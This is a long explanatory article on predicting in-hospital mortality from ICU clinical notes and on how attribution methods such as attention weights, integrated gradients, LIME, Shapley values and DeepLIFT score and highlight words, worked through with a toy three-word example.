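# Highlighting the passages in clinical notes that drive a mortality prediction

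## How a model predicts death from clinical notes

A mortality prediction model estimates the probability that a patient will die within a stated period, such as the current hospital stay or the 30 days after discharge. For many years intensive care units made these estimates with scores such as APACHE and SAPS, which add up points for age, chronic illness and abnormal measurements. Newer models can also read the free text that nurses and doctors write about a patient. Their output is still a single number, which doesn't show a clinician what in the note produced it. Software can therefore highlight the words or passages that moved the estimate by colouring them in the note, as the intensive care model ISeeU2 does.

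One use of the estimate is triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need attention. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025), in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, describe how a dashboard might rank patients by risk after their first 48 hours in intensive care. A risk above a threshold chosen by the unit could then prompt a nurse or a rapid-response team to review the patient. They prefer this to a hard alarm because staff who get too many alarms stop responding to them. The review might lead to closer monitoring, a specialist's opinion, or an earlier conversation about goals of care, meaning what the patient and family want treatment to achieve.

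Benchmarking compares whole hospitals. A unit that takes sicker patients will have more deaths, so a fair comparison measures each unit's deaths against the number a model predicts for patients that ill. The United Kingdom, Australia and Canada run national audits of critical care, often with skilled staff entering the data by hand at each hospital, as Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues (2016) note in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. An audit mostly needs predictions that are right on average. Explanations of single predictions matter far more in triage and goals-of-care conversations, where a clinician has to make a decision about one patient.

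### What notes add to the measurements

Monitors and laboratories supply measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and creatinine. Notes repeat some of these and also describe how the illness developed, what treatment the staff tried and what worried them. Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission…* that free text lets a model pick up some of the care providers' thinking, which the strict format of coded data tends to leave out.

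Notes can also show that a measurement is misleading. Johnson gives the example of a high potassium reading. High potassium can be dangerous for a patient, but red blood cells that burst in the sample tube also release potassium and raise the reading. If someone has commented that the sample haemolysed, a person reading the chart ignores the number at once, which a model given only the number cannot do.

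### From a note to a risk

*Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample note that is typical enough to show how the process works. The patient is a 78-year-old man with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes who came to hospital after altered mental status and general weakness. He is only partly responsive, follows simple commands intermittently and is confused about time and place. His score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep unconsciousness) to 15 (fully alert), is 11. The list of measurements above the note also includes this score, so the two sources overlap.

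A tokeniser first splits the note into tokens, the units of text that a model reads. A common word such as "patient" is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "disoriented" may be split into two or three. The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the others, so "oriented" has a different vector after "not" than after "fully".

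Models of the BERT family, a common choice for this task, place a special marker in front of the note. After the last layer the marker's vector, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole text. A final step turns it into one score for death and one for survival, and then into a probability:

$$z = Wh + b, \qquad P(\text{death}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{death}}}}{e^{z_{\text{death}}} + e^{z_{\text{survival}}}}$$

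Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers the model has learnt. Suppose the man's note scores −0.4 for death and 1.3 for survival (invented figures). The formula then gives a 15% risk of death.

The model learns from thousands of old notes, each labeled with whether the patient died. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model predicts a 15% risk of death, the penalty is 0.16 if the patient survives and 1.9 if the patient dies. Nobody specifies which words matter, so the weights can come to reflect any word pattern that lowers the total penalty, whether or not it makes medical sense. Finding out which words counted in a given note requires a post hoc explanation, which is computed after training and leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

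Generative language models work slightly differently. Ravichandran and colleagues fine-tuned several of them (trained ready-made models further on this one task) to produce the outcome label as the next token after the patient's record.

Older BERT models can read at most 512 tokens at a time. Mahbub and colleagues combined all the notes from each patient's first 24 hours and found that covering most patients would take about 2,000 tokens, so they split the text into blocks of 510 tokens and added two special tokens to each. The newer ModernBERT models used by Ravichandran's and Bakumenko's groups accept 8,192 tokens. If a model does cut a note short, the highlights can't include the missing part, even if it was important.

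### MIMIC-III and the admission-note task

Most of this research uses MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from the critical care units of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 2001 to 2012. *Neural Document Embeddings for Intensive Care Patient Mortality Prediction* (Grnarova, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports that it holds 46,520 patients, 58,976 hospital stays and more than two million notes. Researchers can get access after completing a training course.

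In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, Van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) used this archive to build a benchmark that later studies have reused. They wanted to warn doctors when a patient arrives, since later notes already reflect the decisions doctors made at admission. Hardly any real admission notes are public, so they made substitutes from discharge summaries, which sum up a stay when it ends. They kept only the sections whose content a doctor would know at admission: what brought the patient in and how the illness began, earlier illnesses, medicines on arrival, allergies, physical examination findings, and family and social history. Doctors checked the choice of sections. This produced 48,745 notes of about 400 words each, from which the model has to predict whether the patient died during that stay.

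Hou and Wang (2025) used the same data split to test highlights on clinicians in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. The training set has 3,534 patients who died and 30,420 who survived, and the test set has 1,025 who died and 8,797 who survived, so roughly one patient in ten died.

The "admission notes" are therefore excerpts from documents that doctors finished after they knew how the stay had ended. The effect of this is hard to measure. Van Aken and colleagues found phrases such as "patient deceased" in the admission sections and filtered them out. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), who work on the same task in *ClinStructor*, warn that a phrase like "in critical condition" can also reveal the outcome. A filter for explicit mentions of death will miss such phrases. It will also miss cases where a doctor who knew that the patient had died wrote a fuller history of the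 heart disease responsible. Scores on this benchmark may therefore overstate how well a model would do on notes from the first hours of a stay. Mahbub and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding discharge summaries.

### AUROC and the false alarms it hides

Researchers usually report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is forbidding, but the quantity has a simple reading, which El Khettari, Barthet and colleagues (2026) write out in *Is Clinical Text Enough?*:

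$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the model's risk score, $x^+$ is a randomly chosen patient who died and $x^-$ is a randomly chosen survivor. AUROC is the probability that the model gives the patient who died the higher score; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The van Aken test set contains about nine million pairs of one patient who died and one survivor, and a model with an AUROC of 0.88 ranks about 7.9 million of them correctly.

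AUROC compares one death with one survivor at a time, so it does not reflect how rare deaths are. Ward staff have to consider that rarity because it affects how many alarms are false. A model with an AUROC of about 0.88 might, at its chosen threshold, flag 80% of the patients who will die and 20% of those who will survive. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 will die, it would flag 80 who will die and 180 who will survive, so 69% of its 260 alarms would be false.

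Real results are similar. In the test set of Bakumenko and colleagues, 11% of patients died, and their notes model had an AUROC of 0.876. At a threshold of 50% predicted risk, the model identified 68% of the deaths, and only 37% of the patients it flagged died. (The appendix's column headings for these figures are out of order, but the arithmetic of the F1 score, which combines the two, shows which is which.) When they added vital signs and kept the same threshold, 62% of the flagged patients died, but the model identified only 38% of the deaths.

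When deaths are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) predicts death within 30 days of discharge from 49,832 notes in MIMIC-IV, the successor database, and only about 1,830 of the notes, under 4%, belong to patients who died. With the same 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity as before, 87% of the alarms would be false. K and colleagues discarded survivors to save computing time, until half of the remaining patients were ones who had died. This should leave AUROC about the same, but only 20% of the alarms in their data would be false. At the death rates of a real intensive care unit, most of the highlights that accompany an alarm may therefore be explaining a false one.

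A model with a good AUROC can still predict the wrong percentages. When the percentages are right, about 30 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. Bakumenko's notes model at first gave risks that were too high, so the team rescaled them using a separate set of patients.

### How accurate the models are now

In studies from 2025 and 2026, fine-tuned models that read nothing but notes predict death in hospital with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.89.

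| Study | Prediction | Notes alone | Measurements alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026 | Death in hospital, from the first 48 hours in intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.83–0.88 | 0.86–0.89 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Bakumenko and colleagues, 2025 | The same | 0.876 | 0.855 | 0.891 |
| K and colleagues, 2025 | Death in hospital, from the van Aken admission notes | 0.86–0.89 | not tested | not tested |
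| El Khettari and colleagues, 2026 | Death within three months of discharge, French heart-failure patients | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Models that use only notes predict death about as well as models that use only measurements, and models that combine the two do better than either. *Integrating Text and Time-Series into (Large) Language Models to Predict Medical Outcomes* (2025) also finds that adding measurements over time improves mortality prediction. Because the best systems use both, highlighted passages in a note can explain only part of their predictions. In Bakumenko's combined model, the notes' median share of the influence on the prediction was about 37%.

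*Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (Yang, 2026) reports a larger gain. Adding notes raised the AUROC of one model for kidney-failure patients from 0.59 to 0.68. The comparison favors the notes, because the model without them used only admission details such as age, insurance and religion, and no vital signs.

Larger models have not consistently outperformed smaller ones. In Ravichandran's tests, the compact ModernBERT and a much larger generative model both reached 0.93 when given notes and measurements together. *Integrating Text and Time-Series* reports the highest AUROC for Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, but the older and smaller BioClinicalBERT scored higher on the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, drops when false alarms outnumber true ones.

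Training on the task still seems to matter a great deal. El Khettari and colleagues asked three language models without such training whether each patient would die within three months, and the models did poorly. One model predicted death for every patient when it was given both notes and measurements and restricted to answering 0 or 1. All three models were small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, with four to seven billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the far larger models of late 2026.

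An AUROC for mortality prediction means little unless one knows when the notes stop. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues got 0.79 from simple word counts and 0.84 from their best model on their own benchmark. A year later, Mahbub and colleagues reported 0.87 for death within 48 hours of admission and 0.82 for death within 30 days. Grnarova and colleagues reported the highest score, 0.963 for death in hospital, in 2016, but their model read notes from the whole stay. Those notes can include the patient's last hours, when the text often makes the outcome clear.

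### What a highlight asserts

The model built by Van Aken and colleagues had learnt statistical patterns, only some of which match medical knowledge. When they changed only the patient's age in 20 notes, the predicted risk rose with age, as it should, but with peaks that had no medical reason. They traced these peaks to the death rates of particular age groups in the data. The model also failed to predict a higher risk for a temperature above 105°F (about 40.6°C), which is life-threatening.

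A highlight means that the words affected the model's output, according to a method that gives each token an attribution score, a number for how much it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The words need not describe a cause of death. In one of Yang's models for kidney-failure patients, the most important predictor was the word "hospice", and "dnr", for "do not resuscitate", was also in the top three. These words don't describe causes of death but record a judgement that people had already made about a very ill patient, and 37% of the patients with "hospice" in their notes were still alive after 30 days. Yang's ranking describes the model as a whole, but a highlight on "hospice" in a single note could also correctly show that the word affected the prediction, even though hospice care doesn't cause death.

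*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people. If a model's risk estimate depends on the word "hospice", a highlight on that word is faithful. A highlight on a very high creatinine value would probably satisfy a kidney specialist, since the value points to failing kidneys, but if the model didn't use it, the highlight is plausible and unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case when someone acts on the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the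 prediction is wrong.

Trust calibration means relying on a model's predictions when they are right and discounting them when they are wrong. Following a wrong prediction is overreliance. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of death and the highlight falls on "cardiac arrest" in the family history, where it refers to the patient's father. If the doctor notices this and sets the estimate aside, and the patient goes home well, the highlight has helped to calibrate the doctor's trust.

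Highlights can improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with imaginary software that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted punctuation, so they accept more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

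## How each word gets a score

Highlighting a note requires an attribution score for every token. Several methods produce these scores, and they can give the same word in the same note different scores, sometimes with opposite signs. A toy model with a three-word vocabulary is small enough to check by hand.

The words are "no", "melena" and "intubated". Melena is black stool from bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel, and an intubated patient has a breathing tube in the windpipe. For each combination of words, the table gives the change in the model's predicted risk of death, in percentage points, compared with an empty note.

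| Words in the note | Change in risk |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| no | 0 |
| melena | +10 |
| intubated | +20 |
| no, melena | −2 |
| no, intubated | +20 |
| melena, intubated | +30 |
| no, melena, intubated | +18 |

"Melena" alone raises the risk by 10 points, "no melena" lowers it by 2, and "intubated" adds 20 whatever the other words are. The model therefore handles the negation correctly. If $n$, $m$ and $i$ equal 1 when "no", "melena" and "intubated" are present and 0 when they are absent, one formula reproduces all eight rows:

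$$f = 10m + 20i - 12nm$$

The numbers are made up, but the word comes from a real model. Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, trained a network on nursing notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care. For one patient, "melena" counted as evidence of survival because the text read "stable present wo melena stool", where "wo" means "without".

### Attention weights

Some models already compute numbers that look like word scores. In a transformer, the family that includes BERT, each layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and attention weights set how much each token contributes to the mix. For the marker that summarises the note, the weight on token $t$ is

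$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$ (the query) is a vector computed from the marker, $k_t$ (the key) is a vector computed from token $t$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each token's value $v_t$, a third vector, by that token's weight and adds up the results.

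Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, built a simpler attention model for mortality. It predicts whether patients who leave intensive care alive will die later, using all the notes written up to that point. Their MIMIC-III data covered 45,260 intensive care stays, and 1,898 of these ended in a death later in the same hospital stay. The network slides filters over the text and turns every run of one, two or three words into a vector $h_i$. It then compares each of these vectors with a single query vector $q$ that it learnt in training:

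$$\alpha = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{H^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad v = \sum_{i=1}^{3N} \alpha_i h_i$$

$H$ contains all the phrase vectors, $N$ is the number of tokens, and softmax is the same exponentiate-and-divide step as before. The model's final step computes the risk from $v$ alone.

Adding attention barely changed the model's accuracy. Compared with a version that kept only each filter's strongest response, the model with attention had an AUROC for death in hospital of 0.87 instead of 0.85 with one set of word vectors, and 0.86 instead of 0.87 with another. Reading off the weights takes almost no extra computation, since the model already computes them for its prediction, but it requires a model with attention and access to its internals.

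For individual patients, Lovelace and colleagues drew the ten phrases with the largest weights as a word cloud, adding neighbouring words for context. For one patient at high risk of death, the model gave weight to "cmo", which the team concede is an obvious case. It is short for "comfort measures only" and means staff were no longer trying to prolong life. Like "hospice" in Yang's models, it records a decision people had already made. Mentions of end-of-life care also dominated among the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk, although references to cancer and severe liver disease appeared too.

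Attention weights don't show whether a word raises or lowers the predicted risk. The toy model's eight risks don't determine its attention weights, but suppose the weights were 0.3 for "no", 0.2 for "melena" and 0.5 for "intubated". A display based on them would highlight "no" and "intubated" in the same colour, even though "no" lowers the risk in this note and "intubated" raises it.

Attention weights also don't reflect what the model computes after the attention step. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyzed a model with one attention layer mathematically. If the final weights map a token's value vector to zero, the token adds nothing to the output, however large its attention weight. In their example from a sentiment classifier, attention ranked "popular" as the most important word, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.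 They conclude that post hoc methods give more insight than attention alone. Their proofs cover only the one-layer model, and researchers still dispute how well attention explains predictions in general.

Long notes make the weights harder to use. The model of Lovelace and colleagues read up to 8,000 tokens, enough for the complete notes of three-quarters of patients, so it spread its attention over as many as 24,000 overlapping phrases, with an average weight of about 0.00004. Because the weights add up to 1 for every patient, they can rank the phrases within a note but don't measure how much the top phrase moved the risk, which could be 30 points or a tenth of a point. A transformer with many layers also has several sets of weights, called heads, in each layer, and Lopardo and colleagues note that averaging over the heads and taking the maximum can produce very different explanations. By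 the later layers, the vector at "melena" also contains information from "no", so the weight at that position no longer applies to "melena" alone.

Other mortality models attach the weights to larger units. In *Multimodal temporal-clinical note network for mortality prediction*, Yang, Kuang and Xia (2021) scored whole sections of the notes as well as words. In *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention*, Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2020), whose group built the 2019 model, extracted diagnoses and procedures from the notes and predicted from those.

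### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Computing it requires access to the model's weights and takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many words the note has.

Words aren't numbers, so the software takes the gradient with respect to each token's embedding $e_t$, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The result is another vector, often with hundreds of entries, and someone has to choose how to reduce it to a single score. Taking its length loses the sign. Multiplying it by the embedding, a method called gradient times input, keeps the sign:

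$$s_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f(x)$$

Lopardo and colleagues warn that these variants can contradict one another, so a display labelled "gradient" is hard to interpret unless it shows which variant was used.

In the toy model, each word can be treated as a number that varies continuously from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The gradient is then $-12m$ for "no", $10 - 12n$ for "melena" and 20 for "intubated". With all three words present, the scores are −12, −2 and +20.

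Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though it produced the entire output. A predicted risk also levels off near 100%. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. All the words in a very sick patient's note can therefore get tiny scores. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends scoring the quantity before the final conversion to a probability. This fixes the problem at the last step, but units deeper in the network can still level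 off.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids flat spots by measuring the slope along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual note $x$:

$$\text{IG}_k(x) = (x_k - x'_k) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

Here $k$ indexes the entries of an embedding, and a token's score is the sum over its entries. $\alpha$ is now how far along the path the calculation is, and is unrelated to attention.

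In the toy model, all three dials turn up together along the path. The slope for "melena" is $10 - 12\alpha$, so it falls from +10, when "no" is off, to −2, when "no" is fully on, and averages +4. The slope for "no" falls from 0 to −12 and averages −6, and the slope for "intubated" stays at +20. These scores add up to 18, the full change in risk. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the predictions for the note and the baseline.

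In practice, the software replaces the integral with a sum, usually over 20 to 300 steps. With 20 steps, the toy scores are −6.3, +3.7 and +20, which add up to 17.4 instead of 18. A developer can check this gap and add steps if it is too large. A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of words, so the method remains practical for long notes. But if 400 words share a change of 18 points, each word gets less than a twentieth of a point on average, and small errors can reorder most of the list. The scores also depend on how the model behaves on the inputs along the path, which are faded word vectors that don't match any text someone could write.

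### Leaving a word out

The most direct method removes a word, runs the model again and takes the difference:

$$s_t = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } t)$$

The method needs only a model's predictions, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial model whose inner workings it can't see. Removing "no" raises the toy risk from 18 to 30, so "no" scores −12. Removing "melena" raises the risk from 18 to 20, for a score of −2, and removing "intubated" lowers it from 18 to −2, for a score of +20.

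These scores equal the plain gradients only because the risk in the toy example changes linearly when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A real network is nonlinear, so the two methods would give different scores.

The scores add up to 6, although the three words together changed the risk by 18. Removing either "no" or "melena" cancels the −12 interaction between them, so the method includes the −12 in both words' scores. Counting it twice makes the total 12 points too low.

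Each removal takes a separate run of the model. A 400-word admission note needs 401 runs and an 8,000-token record needs 8,001, while a gradient needs a single backward pass.

Repetition is a worse problem in long notes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. Removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Nurses on successive shifts often record the same facts. If six notes call a patient "intubated", deleting one mention may hardly change the predicted risk, and the most important fact in the record could get no highlight. Deleting all six mentions together helps, unless another note records the same fact in different words, such as "on the ventilator".

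### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier from its predictions alone. The software makes thousands of copies of the note with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's output from which words are left, by minimising

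$$\sum_j \pi_j \Big( f(z_j) - \beta_0 - \sum_t \beta_t z_{jt} \Big)^2$$

Here $z_j$ is the $j$-th copy, and $z_{jt}$ is 1 if that copy still contains word $t$ and 0 if not. The coefficient $\beta_t$ is the score of word $t$. The weight $\pi_j$ is larger for copies that resemble the original, so the formula fits best near the actual note. The user can also limit how many words get a score to keep the result readable.

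If the fit gives equal weight to all eight versions of the toy note, the scores are −6 for "no", +4 for "melena" and +20 for "intubated", with a constant of 3. The formula predicts 21 for the full note, but the true value is 18, because a sum of separate word effects can't reproduce an interaction. If the weighting is so narrow that only the full note and the three copies with one word missing count, the scores become −12 for "no", −2 for "melena" and +20 for "intubated", so whether "melena" gets a positive or negative score depends on the width of the weighting.

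Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found this in practice in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. In one of their texts, the word "came" had a negative score when the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weights fall, was about 0.1, and a positive score when it was above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose it. With the default, their formula gives a copy that has lost half of its distinct words about half the weight of an almost intact one, so LIME's explanations are less local than its name suggests.

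LIME behaves well on very simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0, as long as it uses enough copies.

Clinical notes are harder to score because LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once. A note that says "no melena", "no fever" and "no chest pain" therefore gets a single score for "no", which combines three different effects.

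Long notes also need more copies. In Mardaoui and Garreau's worst-case guarantee of stable scores, the number of copies required grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 512. In practice, the default of 5,000 copies worked well on their reviews, which had about 30 distinct words each, but a 400-word admission note has many more. With too few copies, two runs on the same note can highlight different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) likewise argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's scores.

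The running time depends on the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes.

### Shapley values and the DeepLIFT approximation

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here they divide the change in predicted risk among the words in a note. Each word's score is how much the prediction changes when that word is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the words one at a time to an empty note.

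| Order | no | melena | intubated |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, melena, intubated | 0 | −2 | +20 |
| no, intubated, melena | 0 | −2 | +20 |
| intubated, no, melena | 0 | −2 | +20 |
| melena, no, intubated | −12 | +10 | +20 |
| melena, intubated, no | −12 | +10 | +20 |
| intubated, melena, no | −12 | +10 | +20 |
| Average | −6 | +4 | +20 |

Every row adds up to 18, so the averages do too. "Melena" lowers the risk by 2 when "no" is already there and raises it by 10 when it isn't, and each case occurs in half of the orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose version is known as SHAP, write the general formula as a sum over sets of words:

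$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \Big[ f(S \cup \{t\}) - f(S) \Big]$$

$N$ is the set of all words in the note, $M$ is the number of words in it, and $S$ ranges over every set of those words that leaves out word $t$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $t$.

The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the prediction, an absent word scores zero, and a word's score doesn't fall when the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context. The strength of this argument depends on whether one accepts the conditions, and they don't define what it means for a word to be absent.

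The exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of words. Three words have 8 subsets, but 400 words have about $10^{120}$, so software has to approximate. One option is to sample some of the orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, which uses a regression like LIME's but with weights that make the scores add up exactly. On the toy model it gives −6, +4 and +20, without LIME's left-over constant of 3. Both options run the model on notes with many words missing. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect this could distort the scores, because some combinations of words look like nothing in the training data.

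DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass, but it has to have access to the network's internal units. It runs the network on the note and on a reference input, and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. For a unit with input $u$ and output $y$, it computes a multiplier,

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta u}$$

where $\Delta$ means the difference from the reference. Chaining the multipliers from the output back to the words gives each word's contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the two predictions.

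A small network could produce the toy model's interaction with a unit that computes $\max(0, n + m - 1)$ and a weight of −12 on its output. Between the empty reference note and the full note, $n + m - 1$ rises from −1 to 1 and the unit's output rises from 0 to 1. The output rises half as much as the input, so the multiplier is one half. "No" gets half of −12, which is −6, and "melena" gets 10 − 6 = +4, the same as the Shapley values.

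DeepLIFT doesn't always match them. If a unit outputs the smaller of its two inputs, DeepLIFT's simplest rule gives one input all the credit. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule that splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that make the same prediction for every input can get different DeepLIFT scores, because the scores depend on how each network is wired. Integrated gradients don't have this problem.

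Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez chose DeepLIFT because exact Shapley values were not feasible to compute. DeepLIFT's original rules suit their network, which is convolutional. A transformer needs further rules because its attention multiplies two quantities that both vary with the text. The nursing notes averaged about 1,250 words per patient, but the network accepted at most 500 and cut off the beginning of anything longer.

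### Compared with what?

Most of these scores depend on comparing the note with something else, which the developer has to choose. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

The toy calculations so far have used an empty note as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead a note that contains only "melena", with a risk of +10. The full note's risk is 18, so the scores must now add up to 8. "No" gets −12, "intubated" gets +20, and "melena" gets 0 because it appears in both notes. These scores are more useful than the empty-note scores of −6, +4 and +20 to someone who wants to know how this patient differs from one who is bleeding.

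In practice, no note is perfectly empty to a model, so each method needs a substitute baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for each word. They acknowledge that this matches no valid text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. They also advise checking that the model's prediction at the baseline is close to zero. LIME can replace the words it removes with a marker for "unknown word". Lopardo and colleagues show that a word whose effect resembles the marker's then scores close to zero, regardless of its clinical meaning. SHAP starts from the average prediction, so its scores explain why this patient's predicted risk differs from the average.

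A typical survivor's note is hard to use as a baseline for mortality because notes don't line up word by word. For example, there is no particular word in the survivor's note that "intubated" replaces.

Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez used the average of the word vectors as their reference. Notes shorter than 500 words had blank padding at the front, and most of this padding scored as evidence of survival. Patients who died had longer notes, about 1,430 words on average against 1,230 for survivors, so the model had probably learned to use note length as a shortcut. The researchers would have missed this if they had used padding as the reference, because the padding would not have differed from the reference and would have scored exactly zero.

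### Why the methods disagree about "melena"

With an empty note as the baseline wherever a method needs one, the toy scores fall into two groups.

| Method | no | melena | intubated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full note | −12 | −2 | +20 | 6 |
| Leaving one word out | −12 | −2 | +20 | 6 |
| LIME, narrow weighting | −12 | −2 | +20 | 6 |
| LIME, equal weighting | −6 | +4 | +20 | 18 |
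| Integrated gradients | −6 | +4 | +20 | 18 |
| Shapley values | −6 | +4 | +20 | 18 |
| DeepLIFT | −6 | +4 | +20 | 18 |

All of these numbers are correct. Leaving a word out shows what the model would predict for the same note without that word. When "melena" is removed, "no" is still in the note and the risk rises from 18 to 20, so "melena" was lowering it by 2 points. Shapley values divide the whole 18 points among the three words. That calculation also includes notes without "no", in which "melena" adds 10 points, so the average for "melena" is positive.

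Lundberg and Lee tested a similar case on people. An imaginary sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, but 2 if the patient has both. For a patient with both, leaving out either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, so each gets −3 by that method, while the Shapley values are +1 each. They asked volunteers to divide the credit, and the answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods tested, including LIME. This suggests that people find the Shapley division plausible, but it doesn't show that the division is faithful to the model.

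The difference matters when the scores are shown as colours. With a Shapley score of +4, "melena" would be marked as raising the risk, and a doctor could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the "no", when the phrase as a whole lowers the risk. In the notes that Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez examined, "melena" counted towards survival even though they used approximate Shapley values. The same would happen in the toy model if the interaction with "no" were more negative than −20 instead of −12, but we can't tell from their example whether that was the reason.

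Shapley values and leave-one-out scores agree when "no melena" is scored as one unit. Both give the phrase −2 and "intubated" +20, which add up to 18. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a flu prediction in which "no fatigue" is a single piece of evidence against flu. If the software has already scored the words separately, it can add the Shapley values for "no" and "melena" to get the correct phrase score in this example, −6 + 4 = −2. Adding the leave-one-out scores gives −14 instead of −2, so with that method the software has to remove the whole phrase and run the model again.

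## How scores become marked passages

An attribution method gives each token in the note a numerical score. To turn the scores into a page that a clinician can read, the developer has to decide which words to mark, how strongly to colour them and what to do about text the model never received, and different choices can produce quite different pages from the same scores.

### ISeeU2 and its coloured notes

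Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez built ISeeU2 in 2020 to predict death from nursing notes and mark the passages behind each prediction. They used first intensive care stays from MIMIC-III that lasted more than 48 hours and had at least one nursing note, which gave them 16,970 patients, of whom 1,659 (9.8%) died. Their network predicted death from the nursing notes of the first 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.863. At a threshold of 50%, it identified 72% of the deaths and wrongly flagged 17% of the survivors, so about 31% of the patients it flagged died. With notes from only the first 24 hours, the AUROC fell to 0.816, still well above the 0.745 of SAPS-II, an older point score.

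Word clouds and a heatmap displayed the scores. The word clouds collected the words that counted most towards survival or death. The heatmap showed the text of the notes, with red behind words that raised the predicted risk, blue behind words that lowered it and grey behind words that made little difference. In one patient's word cloud, "melena" counted towards survival, which looked like a mistake because only the heatmap showed the "wo" (without) in front of it.

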